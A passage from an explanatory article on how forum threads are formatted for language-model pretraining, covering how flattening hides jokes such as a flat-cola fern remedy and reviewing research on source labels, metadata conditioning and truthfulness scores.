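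    Paint the tips green. /s
    Give it half a cup of flat cola on Sundays. Mine has never looked better.
        Mine will only drink diet.
```

In the table, each word, punctuation mark, tone tag, line break, indent and end-of-document marker counts as one token. Real tokenizers would give somewhat different totals.

| Format | Documents | Tokens | Context it keeps | Context it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
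| Single comments | 5 | 55 | None beyond the wording | The question, the replies and the other answers |
| Reply paths | 4 | 100 | The question and every comment above | The other answers and any later replies |
| Full indented thread | 1 | 59 | The question, all the answers and the reply structure | None of the thread's structure |

All three keep "/s" unless a cleaning step removes it. None includes the community name, scores, authors, flair or dates. The full thread can still reveal which answers were popular if the pipeline sorts them by score.

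Reply paths use the most tokens because they repeat the question in every document. If the model learns to predict all 100 tokens, it trains on the question four times and the cola advice twice. Roller and colleagues avoided this repeated training by having their model learn to predict only the final comment. In the fern thread, the final comments contain 42 tokens, and the rest would serve only as context.

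The full thread looks like the best option, but the table doesn't show one limitation. Most language models learn to predict text from left to right, so the model learns to predict the cola advice before it reaches dr_spore's reply. The reply can't mark the advice as a joke at that point. The model can learn only that advice like this tends to be followed by jokes.

A community name or score placed before the advice can affect how the model learns it. A label such as "Fern forum, 7 points" would add five tokens to each document. If each comment in the fern thread were a separate document, the labels would raise the thread's total from 55 to 80 tokens. A label would lengthen a Reddit document of average length in Dolma by only about 2%.

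## How models learn which sources to believe

A label such as "Fern forum, 7 points" is useful in training only if the model learns that text after one label differs from text after another. To see why that could matter, treat the answers to a question as a mixture from several types of source, such as sincere posters and jokers. The probability of a particular answer *a* to question *q* is then

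*P*(*a* | *q*) = Σₛ *P*(*s* | *q*) × *P*(*a* | *q*, *s*)

Here *P*(*s* | *q*) is the share of answers that come from source type *s*, and *P*(*a* | *q*, *s*) is how often that type gives answer *a*. The sum runs over all the types.

Suppose 10% of the people who answer questions about brown ferns are jokers, who recommend flat cola 80% of the time. The other 90% are sincere, but 5% of their answers also recommend cola, because some people believe it works. In flattened text, cola appears in 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.125, or 12.5%, of the answers. A model that has learned these frequencies will recommend it 12.5% of the time. If the training text labels each source and the prompt specifies a sincere one, the rate falls to 5%. The remaining 5% are honest mistakes, which a sincerity label can't remove.

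Training favors using the label because it makes the text easier to predict. In this example, knowing the source type cuts the average uncertainty about whether an answer recommends cola from 0.54 bits to 0.33, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Wording can reveal part of the same information. Suppose half of the jokers open with something absurd, such as "As a certified fern surgeon", and 5% of sincere posters do too. A model predicts an answer one token at a time, so it can use the opening to predict the advice that follows.

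| What the model has besides the question | Chance that the source is a joker | Chance of the cola advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 12.5% |
| A "sincere" label | 0% | 5% |
| A "joker" label | 100% | 80% |
| An absurd opening | 53% | 44% |
| A plain opening | 6% | 9% |

The last two rows assume that jokers recommend cola equally often whichever way they open. An absurd opening provides much of the information that the label does, but a plain one provides less, because half of the jokers also open plainly. If everyone opened plainly, the opening would provide no information and the rate would stay at 12.5%. Flattening therefore does the most harm when someone writes a joke in a plain, helpful voice, as in the glue comment.

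### How closely models copy the mixture

The calculation assumes that a model copies the frequencies in its training text, with no preference for true answers. Krestnikov (2026) tested this assumption in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using small models trained from scratch on 5,000 math problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that copied frequencies would split its probability evenly between them.

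When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution. When the errors followed one false rule for each type of problem, it assigned 48.8%, close to an even split. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same pattern. When the false rule was more frequent, accounting for 80% of the solutions, models preferred the false solution in 90% of comparisons.

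Consistency doesn't explain everything, since models did favor the correct solution over another false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem. But the results suggest that models roughly follow the mixture of answers in their training data, with a modest preference for truth when errors are unpredictable. If ten people each invent a different absurd fern remedy, their answers are a little like random errors, while a joke that people repeat in the same form is more like a consistent false rule, which a model may have no tendency to discount. Forum answers are far messier than math problems, so the percentages won't carry over.

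Krestnikov also warns that comparing one sincere answer with one joke can overstate how often a model answers sincerely. Suppose half the answers in a collection recommend wet pebbles, and the other half consist of ten different jokes in equal numbers. A model that copies these frequencies gives the pebble answer a probability of 50% and each joke 5%. The pebble answer is more likely than any single joke, yet half of the model's answers are jokes. In the experiment with random errors, the 86-million-parameter model gave the higher probability to the correct solution in 87.4% of one-to-one comparisons, although that solution had only 59.0% of the probability.

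This affects the margin between sincere answers and jokes, which a developer might use to compare thread formats. The developer can still learn from a change in the margin between formats if both contain the same jokes. The size of the margin is a poor guide to how often the model will joke, so the developer should also add up the probabilities of as many known joke answers as possible.

### Formal style as a sign of reliability

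Models respond to style when two texts disagree. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset.) One version of a person's life might read like a newspaper article and the other like a social media post. Each version appeared in five different wordings, so neither appeared more often than the other.

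The researchers then compared the probabilities that the model gave to short statements of each version. The newspaper's version received a higher probability than the social media version 60.7% of the time, and a higher probability than a novel's version 63.9% of the time. Correctly spelled text received a higher probability than misspelled text 59.5% of the time. In a separate family of models, the advantage of newspapers over social media grew with model size.

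This preference would probably favor a joke in tidy, formal prose over a sincere comment from an expert who types carelessly. But the biographies were synthetic and were introduced after pretraining, so the experiment can't show how much style affects what a model learns from an ordinary forum comment among billions of other documents.

### Learning to prefer a named source

In the mixture, a label separates two sets of answers, and whoever asks a question has to choose the right label. A label might also change what a model learns, so that it answers differently even when the question has no label. That would be useful for forum data, because people rarely tell an AI assistant what kind of source they want.

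In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) used 60 fictional chatbots to test how models learn which sources to believe. The training text gave two conflicting descriptions of what each chatbot did, one attributed to "TechNews" and the other to "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, it also included unsourced descriptions that matched one of the two. The researchers varied how often these matched TechNews, and called that share TechNews's reliability.

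The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on this text and then asked it about the other 20 chatbots. The text gave only two conflicting descriptions of each, so the model could choose between them only by using what it had learned about the sources.

| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

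The model followed the better source without being told which one it was. A model that gave TechNews a 75% chance of being right and always chose the more likely answer would follow TechNews every time, so the 92% in the third row doesn't mean that this model overrated TechNews.

The test was much easier than learning from a forum. There were only two sources, they disagreed about every chatbot, and the confirming descriptions were easy to match to one of them. The model also only had to recall a description. Berglund and colleagues tried a harder version, in which the model had to behave like the chatbot that the reliable source described, but their early results were inconclusive.

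A name like TechNews might have meant something to GPT-3 before the experiment. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, ruled this out by using random strings as source labels. They worked with Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people:

1. They replaced each person's name with a made-up alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra.
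2. They wrote definitions that linked aliases to names. Each definition began with one of two random six-character tags.
3. In the first stage of training, definitions with the reliable tag agreed with a set of questions and answers about the alias. For example, the text might say that xyz was a queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag always disagreed with the answers.
4. In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, with both tags but no questions or answers.
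5. The researchers then asked about the new aliases.

The model answered better when a new alias had come with the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear across 20 repetitions. By the end of each stage, the model predicted the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, so a developer who checked only that measure would have missed the effect.

The model's preference for definitions with the reliable tag grew as the tags better predicted which definitions were right, and it disappeared when the tags predicted nothing. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true ones with the unreliable tag. Similarly, a model that learned to discount text labeled r/shittyaskscience might also discount the occasional correct answer there.

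*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that in both experiments the model inferred how reliable each source was from the rest of its training data. That explanation fits the main results, but one of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' findings is hard to explain. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag. When they combined the two stages of training, it did better with the reliable tag, and they don't know why the order mattered. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will treat an unfamiliar community name as neutral.

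The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It weakened as each training step used more examples, but the model's general performance also fell, so the cause is unclear. Neither experiment used natural text or pretrained a large model on labeled documents.

Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that "reliable" here means supported by other texts. They attributed conflicting biographies to invented newspapers and varied how many unlabeled texts supported each newspaper's version. The model showed almost no preference when support was equal, but increasingly preferred the better-supported newspaper as the balance shifted. They also reversed the model's preference for newspaper style over novels by making nine out of ten supporting texts agree with the novels.

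A source gains credibility with a model by agreeing with the rest of the training text, whether or not that text is true. A joke community that repeats a widespread myth could look more reliable than an expert who corrects it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models and found that repetition can also override a source cue in a prompt.

When Li and colleagues moved the newspaper's name from the beginning of each biography to the end, the model's internal representations no longer separated the two groups of newspapers. This result supports putting a community's name before a comment.

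### Truthful personas

A source label would be more useful if a model could apply what it had learned about a source to new subjects. The *persona hypothesis* is one account of how it could do this. According to *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023), truthful writers share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can learn to represent these writers as a group, or "persona", and infer from the text so far whether that group would have written what comes next.

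In one test, researchers asked Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, the questions in *TruthfulQA* and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal numbers just before it answered. The classifier predicted better than chance whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score of about 65. This fits the mixture formula, in which the likely source depends on the question. For example, a strange question about evolving wings makes a joke answer more likely before anyone has replied.

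The researchers also fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 164. Its share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human raters. The two sets of questions covered unrelated facts, so the model had probably learned a general way of answering. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the share of truthful answers to 10%, according to the automated judge.

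Some of the improvement may come from answering patterns that suit this test. Joshi and colleagues point out that many *TruthfulQA* questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. On a different set of common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, which could easily be chance.

Researchers built an artificial world of arithmetic to find out what kind of training text produces a persona. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition, so that applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5, but an author who wrongly used it for subtraction would write 1. Every equation began with a token that identified its invented author.

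In one version of the data, authors A and B used the true meaning of all four symbols at least 80% of the time, while C used the false meaning at least 80% of the time. In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful about only two of the four symbols, with little overlap. Both versions included four more authors, D to G, whose equations used only three of the symbols. D was untruthful about all three, G was truthful about all three, and E and F were in between. The researchers trained small models from scratch on each version and tested how they completed equations by D to G that used the fourth symbol.

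In the first version, the models tended to give true answers for G and false ones for D, even though they had never seen either author use that symbol. The second version showed no such clear pattern, and the models mostly gave false answers for G because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about that symbol. The models had seen the true meaning of every symbol in both versions, but only the first version included a group of authors who were truthful about everything.

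Forum communities may provide that kind of structure. People on r/shittyaskscience joke about every branch of science, while r/askscience bans jokes, so the forum's name helps predict whether an answer is serious even when the subject is new to the forum. Individual users are more like the authors in the second version, because the same person may answer seriously in one forum and joke in another.

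This comparison goes beyond what the experiment tested. Every equation was labeled with its author, whereas in flattened forum text the author has to be inferred. The true and false meanings were also equally easy to compute, but a joke and a correct explanation may differ in difficulty.

A further test suggests that labels don't erase false answers. Simple classifiers could recover both the true and false results of an equation from the model's internal numbers, whichever author it named. The model seems to have computed both results and then output the one that matched the author. If language models process labeled jokes similarly, a prompt that resembles a joke forum could still lead them to repeat the jokes.

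Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) later showed, in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, that a model can learn to separate true from false text even when both have the same style. They trained tiny models on pairs of statements. In each pair, either both statements were true or both had randomly chosen answers, so the truth of the first was evidence about the second.

If ρ is the share of true pairs and there are many possible answers, knowing which kind of pair it is reading saves a model

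*H*(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the second answer. The saving is 1 bit when half of the pairs are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the models learned the distinction, although they memorized the facts first and needed about a million examples before they began to separate true pairs from false ones. They also learned it when 99.9% of the pairs were true, but not when all of them were.

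The experiment supports labeling some jokes instead of deleting them all, because a model that never sees insincere text may not learn to recognize it. The evidence is only suggestive, since the experiment used random false answers and jokes aren't random. It also treated the most common answer as true, so a sufficiently popular joke would have counted as true.

Ravfogel and colleagues found a related effect in Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model pretrained on ordinary text. They asked it to complete statements about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.6 times less likely after two false statements than after two true ones. Earlier comments in a thread could likewise be evidence about what comes next. Splitting a thread into single comments, as Dolma does, removes this evidence along with the community name.

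This also requires false statements in real text to appear near other false statements. The researchers checked news articles and found that events labeled "certain-false" occurred together about twice as often as chance would predict. But this label marks events that an article says did not happen, such as a canceled meeting, rather than false claims. The check is therefore weak evidence about misinformation and even weaker evidence about jokes.

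### Keeping useful facts among junk

Labels may also help a model remember useful facts when most of its training text isn't worth remembering. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this with invented biographies that gave details such as a person's birthday, university and employer. They estimated how many bits of this information a model stored per parameter.

They then mixed useful biographies with junk. The useful biographies made up one eighth of the tokens and appeared 100 times each during training. The junk came from a pool of 100 million people, so large that most of them appeared less than once on average. Adding the junk reduced the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of up to 20, compared with training on the useful biographies alone.

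Putting the same special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss in stored knowledge caused by junk data from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. When each useful biography appeared 300 times, the model trained with the token stored as much as a model that had seen the biographies 100 times without junk. Nobody told the model what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" before every paragraph from Wikipedia, and suggest that adding domain names to all training documents would help a model find the best sources by itself.

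The token also helped when it marked the junk instead of the useful text. A developer who can identify joke communities might therefore try giving them all one shared label and leaving other sources unlabeled. This would take less work than collecting complete metadata, but it wouldn't help with jokes in serious forums.

The junk biographies were facts about other people that rarely appeared more than once. They were not false and didn't contradict the useful biographies, so the experiment tests which facts a model retains. It can't show whether a label would make the model choose pebbles over cola. Many forum comments resemble this junk because they contain details that never appear again, but thousands of people repost a copypasta. When the junk consisted of only 1,000 people's biographies, repeated many times, it didn't reduce the model's capacity for useful facts at all.

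The mix of data may matter more for small expert forums. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) examines training on a mix of fact-dense text and ordinary web pages. If the dense text makes up less than a certain share of the mix, or the model is below a certain size, learning the facts isn't worth the capacity it would take, and adding the dense text may bring no benefit. The proposed remedies are to repeat a smaller selection of the facts more often or to rewrite them more compactly. A label might not be enough for a model to learn from a fern forum that makes up a tiny part of its training data.

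A single token that separates two kinds of invented biography is also a much simpler signal than thousands of community names, each of which covers a mix of good advice, mistakes and jokes. Researchers have since tested source labels on web pages at a scale closer to ordinary pretraining.

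## Adding source labels during pretraining

*Metadata conditioning* means placing metadata before each training document, so the model learns to predict the text given its source. Most research uses web addresses, because crawlers already record them. An address can restore some of the context that flattening removes from a forum page, such as the subreddit's name.

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced source labels to the pretraining of large language models. Every training sequence began with a "control code" that identified its source, such as "Wikipedia", "Reviews" or "Horror". The 140 GB of training text included submissions from 45 subreddits. After training, a user could choose a code and get text in that style. With the code "Relationships", the model continued the opening "My neighbor is" with "a jerk and I don't know what to do". With "Legal", it continued the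 same opening with "threatening to sue me for not letting him use my pool".

A developer can also use the codes to estimate where a text came from, by comparing the probabilities that the model gives the text after different codes. Keskar and colleagues proposed this as a way to study training data, but it might also help to find jokes that have lost their source. If a comment is five times as probable after the code for a mock-science forum as after the code for a serious one, the odds that it is a joke are multiplied by five. The two forums need to cover the same subjects, or the comparison would mostly reflect the topic.

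CTRL, released in 2019, was trained with labels for some subreddits. Its "Opinion" code marks text from r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue with them, and its "Thought" code marks text from r/showerthoughts, where people share odd passing thoughts. *BOLD* (2021) used both codes to measure social bias in the model's output. Neither the CTRL paper nor *BOLD* measured whether the model's answers were more truthful after one code than after another.

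### Labels first, then plain text

CTRL always expects a code, but most questions to an AI assistant don't come with one. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, dealt with this by removing the labels near the end of training. Their method, MeCo (short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown"), works as follows:

1. Take the domain name from each document's address and write it before the text, as in "URL: en.wikipedia.org", followed by a blank line.
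2. Train on these labeled documents for the first 90% of the run. The model can use the label to predict the document, but the loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) counts only the document's own tokens.
3. Train on different documents, without labels, for the last 10%.

For a document with tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and a label *c*, the loss is

*L*(θ) = −Σᵢ log *P*_θ(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁, *c*)

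where θ stands for the model's parameters and the sum runs over the *n* document tokens. Ordinary pretraining uses the same formula without *c*, as does the last stage of MeCo. In preliminary experiments, counting the label's tokens in the loss slightly lowered test scores.

Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on web pages from DCLM and gave them ten multiple-choice tests, including *TruthfulQA*. The prompts contained five worked examples and no source labels.

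| Training method | Training tokens | Average of ten tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 160 billion | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| No labels | 240 billion | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| MeCo | 160 billion | 56.7 | 38.5 |
| 90% labeled and 10% unlabeled, mixed throughout | 160 billion | 56.4 | 39.9 |
| Labels never withdrawn | 160 billion | 50.3 | 41.0 |

MeCo matched the average score of a model trained on 50% more text. The labels also reduced the harm from packing unrelated documents into one sequence. When models could use text from neighboring documents, the average score fell by 0.7 points without labels and 0.1 points with them.

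The last row shows why the final stage matters. When every training document had a label, the model's scores fell on some unlabeled tests, from 42.7 to 28.8 on ARC-Challenge (difficult science questions) and from 64.8 to 37.2 on CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), but it had the highest TruthfulQA score in the table.

A model can score well on TruthfulQA and still perform poorly overall. During ordinary training, the TruthfulQA score fell from 39.1 after 16 billion tokens to 35.2 after 160 billion, while the average over all ten tests rose from 48.7 to 55.7. A model that has learned less has probably picked up fewer popular misconceptions. Anyone who uses TruthfulQA to judge source labels should check whether a model scored higher only because it learned less.

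### How reliable the TruthfulQA gain is

The rise from 35.2 to 38.5 is only part of the evidence on whether source labels make a model more truthful. Gao and colleagues also tested other model sizes and two less heavily filtered web collections, C4 and RefinedWeb.

| Parameters and training data | TruthfulQA without labels | TruthfulQA with MeCo |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million, DCLM | 39.2 | 37.9 |
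| 1.6 billion, DCLM | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3 billion, DCLM | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion, DCLM | 35.2 | 35.0 |
| 1.6 billion, C4 | 32.0 | 39.5 |
| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | 36.7 | 38.9 |

The average score across ten tests rose in all six comparisons, but the TruthfulQA score rose in only three, all with the 1.6-billion-parameter model. The lack of improvement in the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models suggests that source labels don't reliably make models more truthful.

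Some of this variation comes from the small size of the test. Its 817 questions are a sample of all the misconceptions that someone could ask about, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. For a score *m*, written as a fraction, the standard error is at most

√(*m*(1 − *m*)/817)

For a score of 36%, the standard error is about 1.7 points. This is an upper limit, because some of the published scores don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers, which suggests that the test gave partial credit. The difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.4 points if their errors are independent. Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they treat it as more than chance.

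MeCo's 3.3-point gain on DCLM is only 1.4 standard errors. Its 7.5-point gain on C4 is 3.2 standard errors, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. Ordinary training gave its lowest scores with C4, and labels may help more when the text is more mixed in quality. That would be encouraging for forum data, but Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, so the gain could still be due to a lucky training run. They did repeat the last 10% of one ordinary run with three different sets of documents, and TruthfulQA scores ranged from 34.7 to 35.5, but this doesn't measure how much chance affects the first 90%.

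### Grouping documents without naming the source

A source label could help because the model already has information about the source it names, or simply because it shows which documents belong together. To separate these effects, Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with its own random string, so that all Wikipedia pages, for example, shared one meaningless label.

| Label | Average of ten tests | TruthfulQA |
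|---|---|---|
| Domain name | 56.7 | 38.5 |
| Random string for each domain | 56.7 | 37.9 |
| Full address | 56.8 | 35.6 |
| Ending only, such as "org" | 56.2 | 38.1 |
| Short topic written by another model | 56.6 | 38.6 |

On average, the random strings did as well as the real names. Grouping pages by source therefore seems to matter more than the name of the source, at least for general test scores. This fits the experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, in which a model learned to rely on random tags. A forum pipeline might get the same benefit from an arbitrary identifier for each community.

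Labels for small sources seem to matter too. When only the most common 2% of domains kept their names and the rest became "unknown", the average fell to 56.3. A pipeline that labeled only large subreddits might similarly lose some of the benefit.

But domain names group forum posts poorly. Posts from r/askscience and r/shittyaskscience get the same label, "www.reddit.com", although the two forums differ mainly in sincerity. Full addresses distinguish them, but the model trained with full addresses scored 35.6 on TruthfulQA, close to the score without labels. This is weak evidence against subreddit labels, because the 2.9-point difference from the domain-name model could be chance and pages from www.reddit.com make up only 0.063% of the DCLM documents.

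### 4chan and factmonster in the prompt

One clear advantage of real names over random strings is that a user can put a recognizable source in the prompt. Gao and colleagues tested the finished MeCo model on questions preceded by the web address of either 4chan or factmonster, a trivia site. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Address in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
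|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

On CommonsenseQA, scores with the two addresses differed by 7.3 points, mostly because factmonster raised the score rather than because 4chan lowered it. Factmonster is a trivia site whose pages probably resemble quiz questions, so the model may have benefited from a familiar format as much as from a reliable source. The experiment didn't include TruthfulQA or any questions with joke answers.

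A separate experiment did include TruthfulQA, this time with worked examples and an invented address, www.factcheckfun.com. The address raised MeCo's score from 38.5 to 40.1 and the score of the model trained without labels from 35.2 to 37.1, so training with labels wasn't necessary for this effect. The words "fact check" may have been enough, as they might be in any prompt.

### Which labels help

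Two studies from 2025, with two authors in common, reached different conclusions about the value of labels other than URLs. The first, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, May 2025), trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. Throughout training, 90% of the text had labels and the other 10% had empty labels.

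Full web addresses were the only labels that helped. A model trained with them needed 60 billion tokens to match the test scores of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for educational quality or for topic and format made no clear difference. Adding the quality label to the address lowered the average test score to 46.1, below the 46.7 of a model trained without labels. Fan and colleagues suggest that the two labels gave conflicting signals.

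They also tried MeCo's schedule, with labels for the first 90% of training and none for the last 10%, and found no improvement in the average. The original result may still be right, since they used different data, models and testing software from Gao and colleagues, but a developer shouldn't expect the same gain from every training setup.

In November 2025, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found in *Beyond URLs* that the earlier labels had been too coarse. They replaced the three-level quality label with a two-digit score, and the 576 combinations of topic and format with short descriptions written by a language model.

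| Label before the text | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full address | 47.7 |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality, two-digit score | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 |
| Five tokens with no assigned meaning | 47.1 |

The finer labels helped, but combining the two-digit quality score with the address added nothing in the end, although it sped up early learning. A developer labeling forum posts with a community, score, date and flair can't assume that each extra field will bring another gain.

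The five extra tokens in the last row were the same before every labeled document, so they gave no information about its source. They still produced about 40% of the gain from addresses. The model used these tokens differently for good and bad documents, which suggests that it had learned to recognize quality from the text itself. A test of subreddit labels should therefore include meaningless labels for comparison.

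Even if these results favor detailed labels such as a subreddit's name, a simple "joke" label with only a few possible values could still help a model separate sincere answers from jokes. It could do so without changing scores on the nine tests, since they measure general knowledge and reasoning, and neither study included TruthfulQA. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiment, a single token greatly improved the recall of useful facts, which shows that a coarse label can be valuable when it marks an important difference.

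*Beyond URLs* also tested which parts of an address matter. The domain name alone gave an average of 47.2 and the part after it gave 46.9, both below the full address's 47.7. On Reddit, the part after the domain usually includes the subreddit and a shortened version of the thread's title, so a full address could restore some of the question that a single-comment format leaves out. Including the address also makes training loss a less reliable measure of progress, because the model can copy words from the address when it predicts the page, and its loss then falls faster than its understanding improves.

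Labels can also go after the text, so that the model learns to predict them from the document. This may encourage it to form a better summary of what it has read. With free topic descriptions, the average was 47.3 whether they came first or last. Coarse quality labels worked better at the end (47.1) than at the beginning (46.6). For forum posts, a developer could put the joke label last and train the model to predict it, which would resemble training a sarcasm detector during pretraining. But the label, like a reply below a joke, would come too late to affect how the model learns the joke's claims.

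### Making a label stronger

A source label in the prompt changes the probability of each possible next token, and a developer can amplify that change. Fan and colleagues used the formula

new score = *u* + γ(*l* − *u*)

Here *u* is the model's raw score for a token without the label, *l* is its score with the label, and γ controls the strength of the label's effect. When γ is 1, the result is the ordinary labeled prediction. They mostly set γ to 1.5.

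In the fern example, 12.5% of all answers recommended cola, compared with 5% of sincere answers. If the model were choosing only between cola and some other advice, setting γ to 1.5 with a "sincere" label would lower the chance of cola to about 3%. This is below the rate among sincere people, so the method can counteract some honest mistakes as well as jokes, but only mistakes that are more common among jokers. If sincere people were more likely than jokers to repeat a myth, a stronger "sincere" label would make the model repeat it more often.

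Fan and colleagues point out that the adjusted numbers no longer represent the model's uncertainty. They also found that topic and format labels were useful for steering a model even though they hadn't sped up training, so a label can give a developer control over the output without improving results on general tests.

### Short questions without labels

In the May study, addresses raised the average from 46.7 to 47.8 when the prompt contained five worked examples, but only from 46.7 to 46.9 when it contained none. This matters because people usually ask forum-style questions without giving examples.

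Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested metadata conditioning on strings of symbols generated from invented grammars. Each grammar had five levels of rules, with two possible sets of rules at each level, which made 32 grammars. They trained some models with labels on half of the strings, and these labels revealed the choice of rules at one, three or all five levels. They then gave each model the beginning of an unlabeled string and checked whether it could complete the string grammatically.

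| Levels revealed in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10-symbol prompt | 25-symbol prompt | 50-symbol prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

With five-symbol prompts, models trained with detailed labels almost always failed. Labels for one or three levels helped modestly with longer prompts, but labels for all five levels never clearly helped.

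Higuchi and colleagues explain the failure by dividing the model's task into two parts, as in the mixture of sincere posters and jokers. The model has to infer the likely label from the prompt, then continue the text to match that label. Labeled training makes the second part easier to learn but gives the model less practice at the first. Tests with simple classifiers supported this explanation. After a short prompt, the classifiers did little better than chance at identifying the grammar from the activations of models trained with three or five levels of labels, but they did better with models trained without labels.

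The average loss on unlabeled text was almost the same for all these models, so a developer who monitored only that number would have missed the problem. The same is likely true for forum data.

A question such as "Why are my fern's tips going brown?" gives little evidence about whether a sincere gardener or a joker will answer. A model trained with source labels might be worse at inferring this when the label is missing. The collapse to 0% is unlikely to occur with ordinary language, because a few words usually give much more evidence about their source than five symbols from an invented grammar. Still, developers should test a model trained with labels on short questions, both with no label and with a default label for a sincere source. If the default label fixes the problem, the application can add it to every prompt.

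At least one large model has used source labels despite these uncertainties. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters, of which it uses 11 billion for each token. Each training example began with readable labels for the type of content, language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model learned to predict the labels as well as the text. After that, the labels remained in the examples but no longer counted in the loss.

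This differs from MeCo, which never trains the model to predict the labels. Learning to predict them teaches a model how common each source is, while the later stage focuses on how to use a known source. StepFun did not report a comparison with an unlabeled version, so the model's strong performance doesn't show that the labels helped. The company also did not say whether its source labels distinguish one subreddit from another.

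### KoCo's evidence on reliable sources

The most direct claim that source labels improve truthfulness comes from Li, Cai and Shen (2026), in *KoCo*. They had a language model with 4 billion parameters read each document and its address, and then write a label with three parts:

- the source, such as an academic publication, a community or a personal page
- the content, such as news, opinion, discussion or instruction
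- the stability, meaning how long the information is likely to remain valid.

The researchers trained the 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model on another 8 billion tokens with these labels, then put different labels before the TruthfulQA questions.

| Source | Content | Stability | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal (X) | Opinion | Ephemeral | 34.75 |
| Community (4chan) | Opinion | Ephemeral | 35.07 |
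| Community (Reddit) | Discussion | Ephemeral | 35.35 |
| No label | No label | No label | 36.61 |
| Academic (official documentation) | Instructional | Long-term | 37.89 |
| Publication (official FAQ) | Instructional | Long-term | 40.39 |

Li, Cai and Shen conclude that the model had learned which sources are reliable, and that users can reduce false answers by naming a trustworthy one. The order of the scores fits this explanation, since all three informal sources are below the unlabeled score and both official ones are above it. If the six scores were in random order, this would happen only 1 time in 60. But the three informal labels are similar, so they are not three independent tests.

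The sizes of the differences are less convincing. The standard error is about 2.4 points, so the Reddit label's effect of 1.26 points is only about half a standard error, and the FAQ label's gain of 3.78 points is about 1.6 standard errors. The FAQ and Reddit labels differ by 5.04 points, or 2.1 standard errors, but six scores make 15 possible pairs, and picking one of the largest differences makes a chance result more likely.

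This calculation may be too cautious, because the same model answered the same questions each time. With results for each question, a developer could find the standard deviation *s* of the changes and calculate the standard error of the average change as *s*/√817. If *s* were 20 points, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the FAQ label's gain would be clear. If *s* were 60 points, the standard error would be 2.1 points and the gain would remain uncertain. The published totals don't show which value of *s* is closer.

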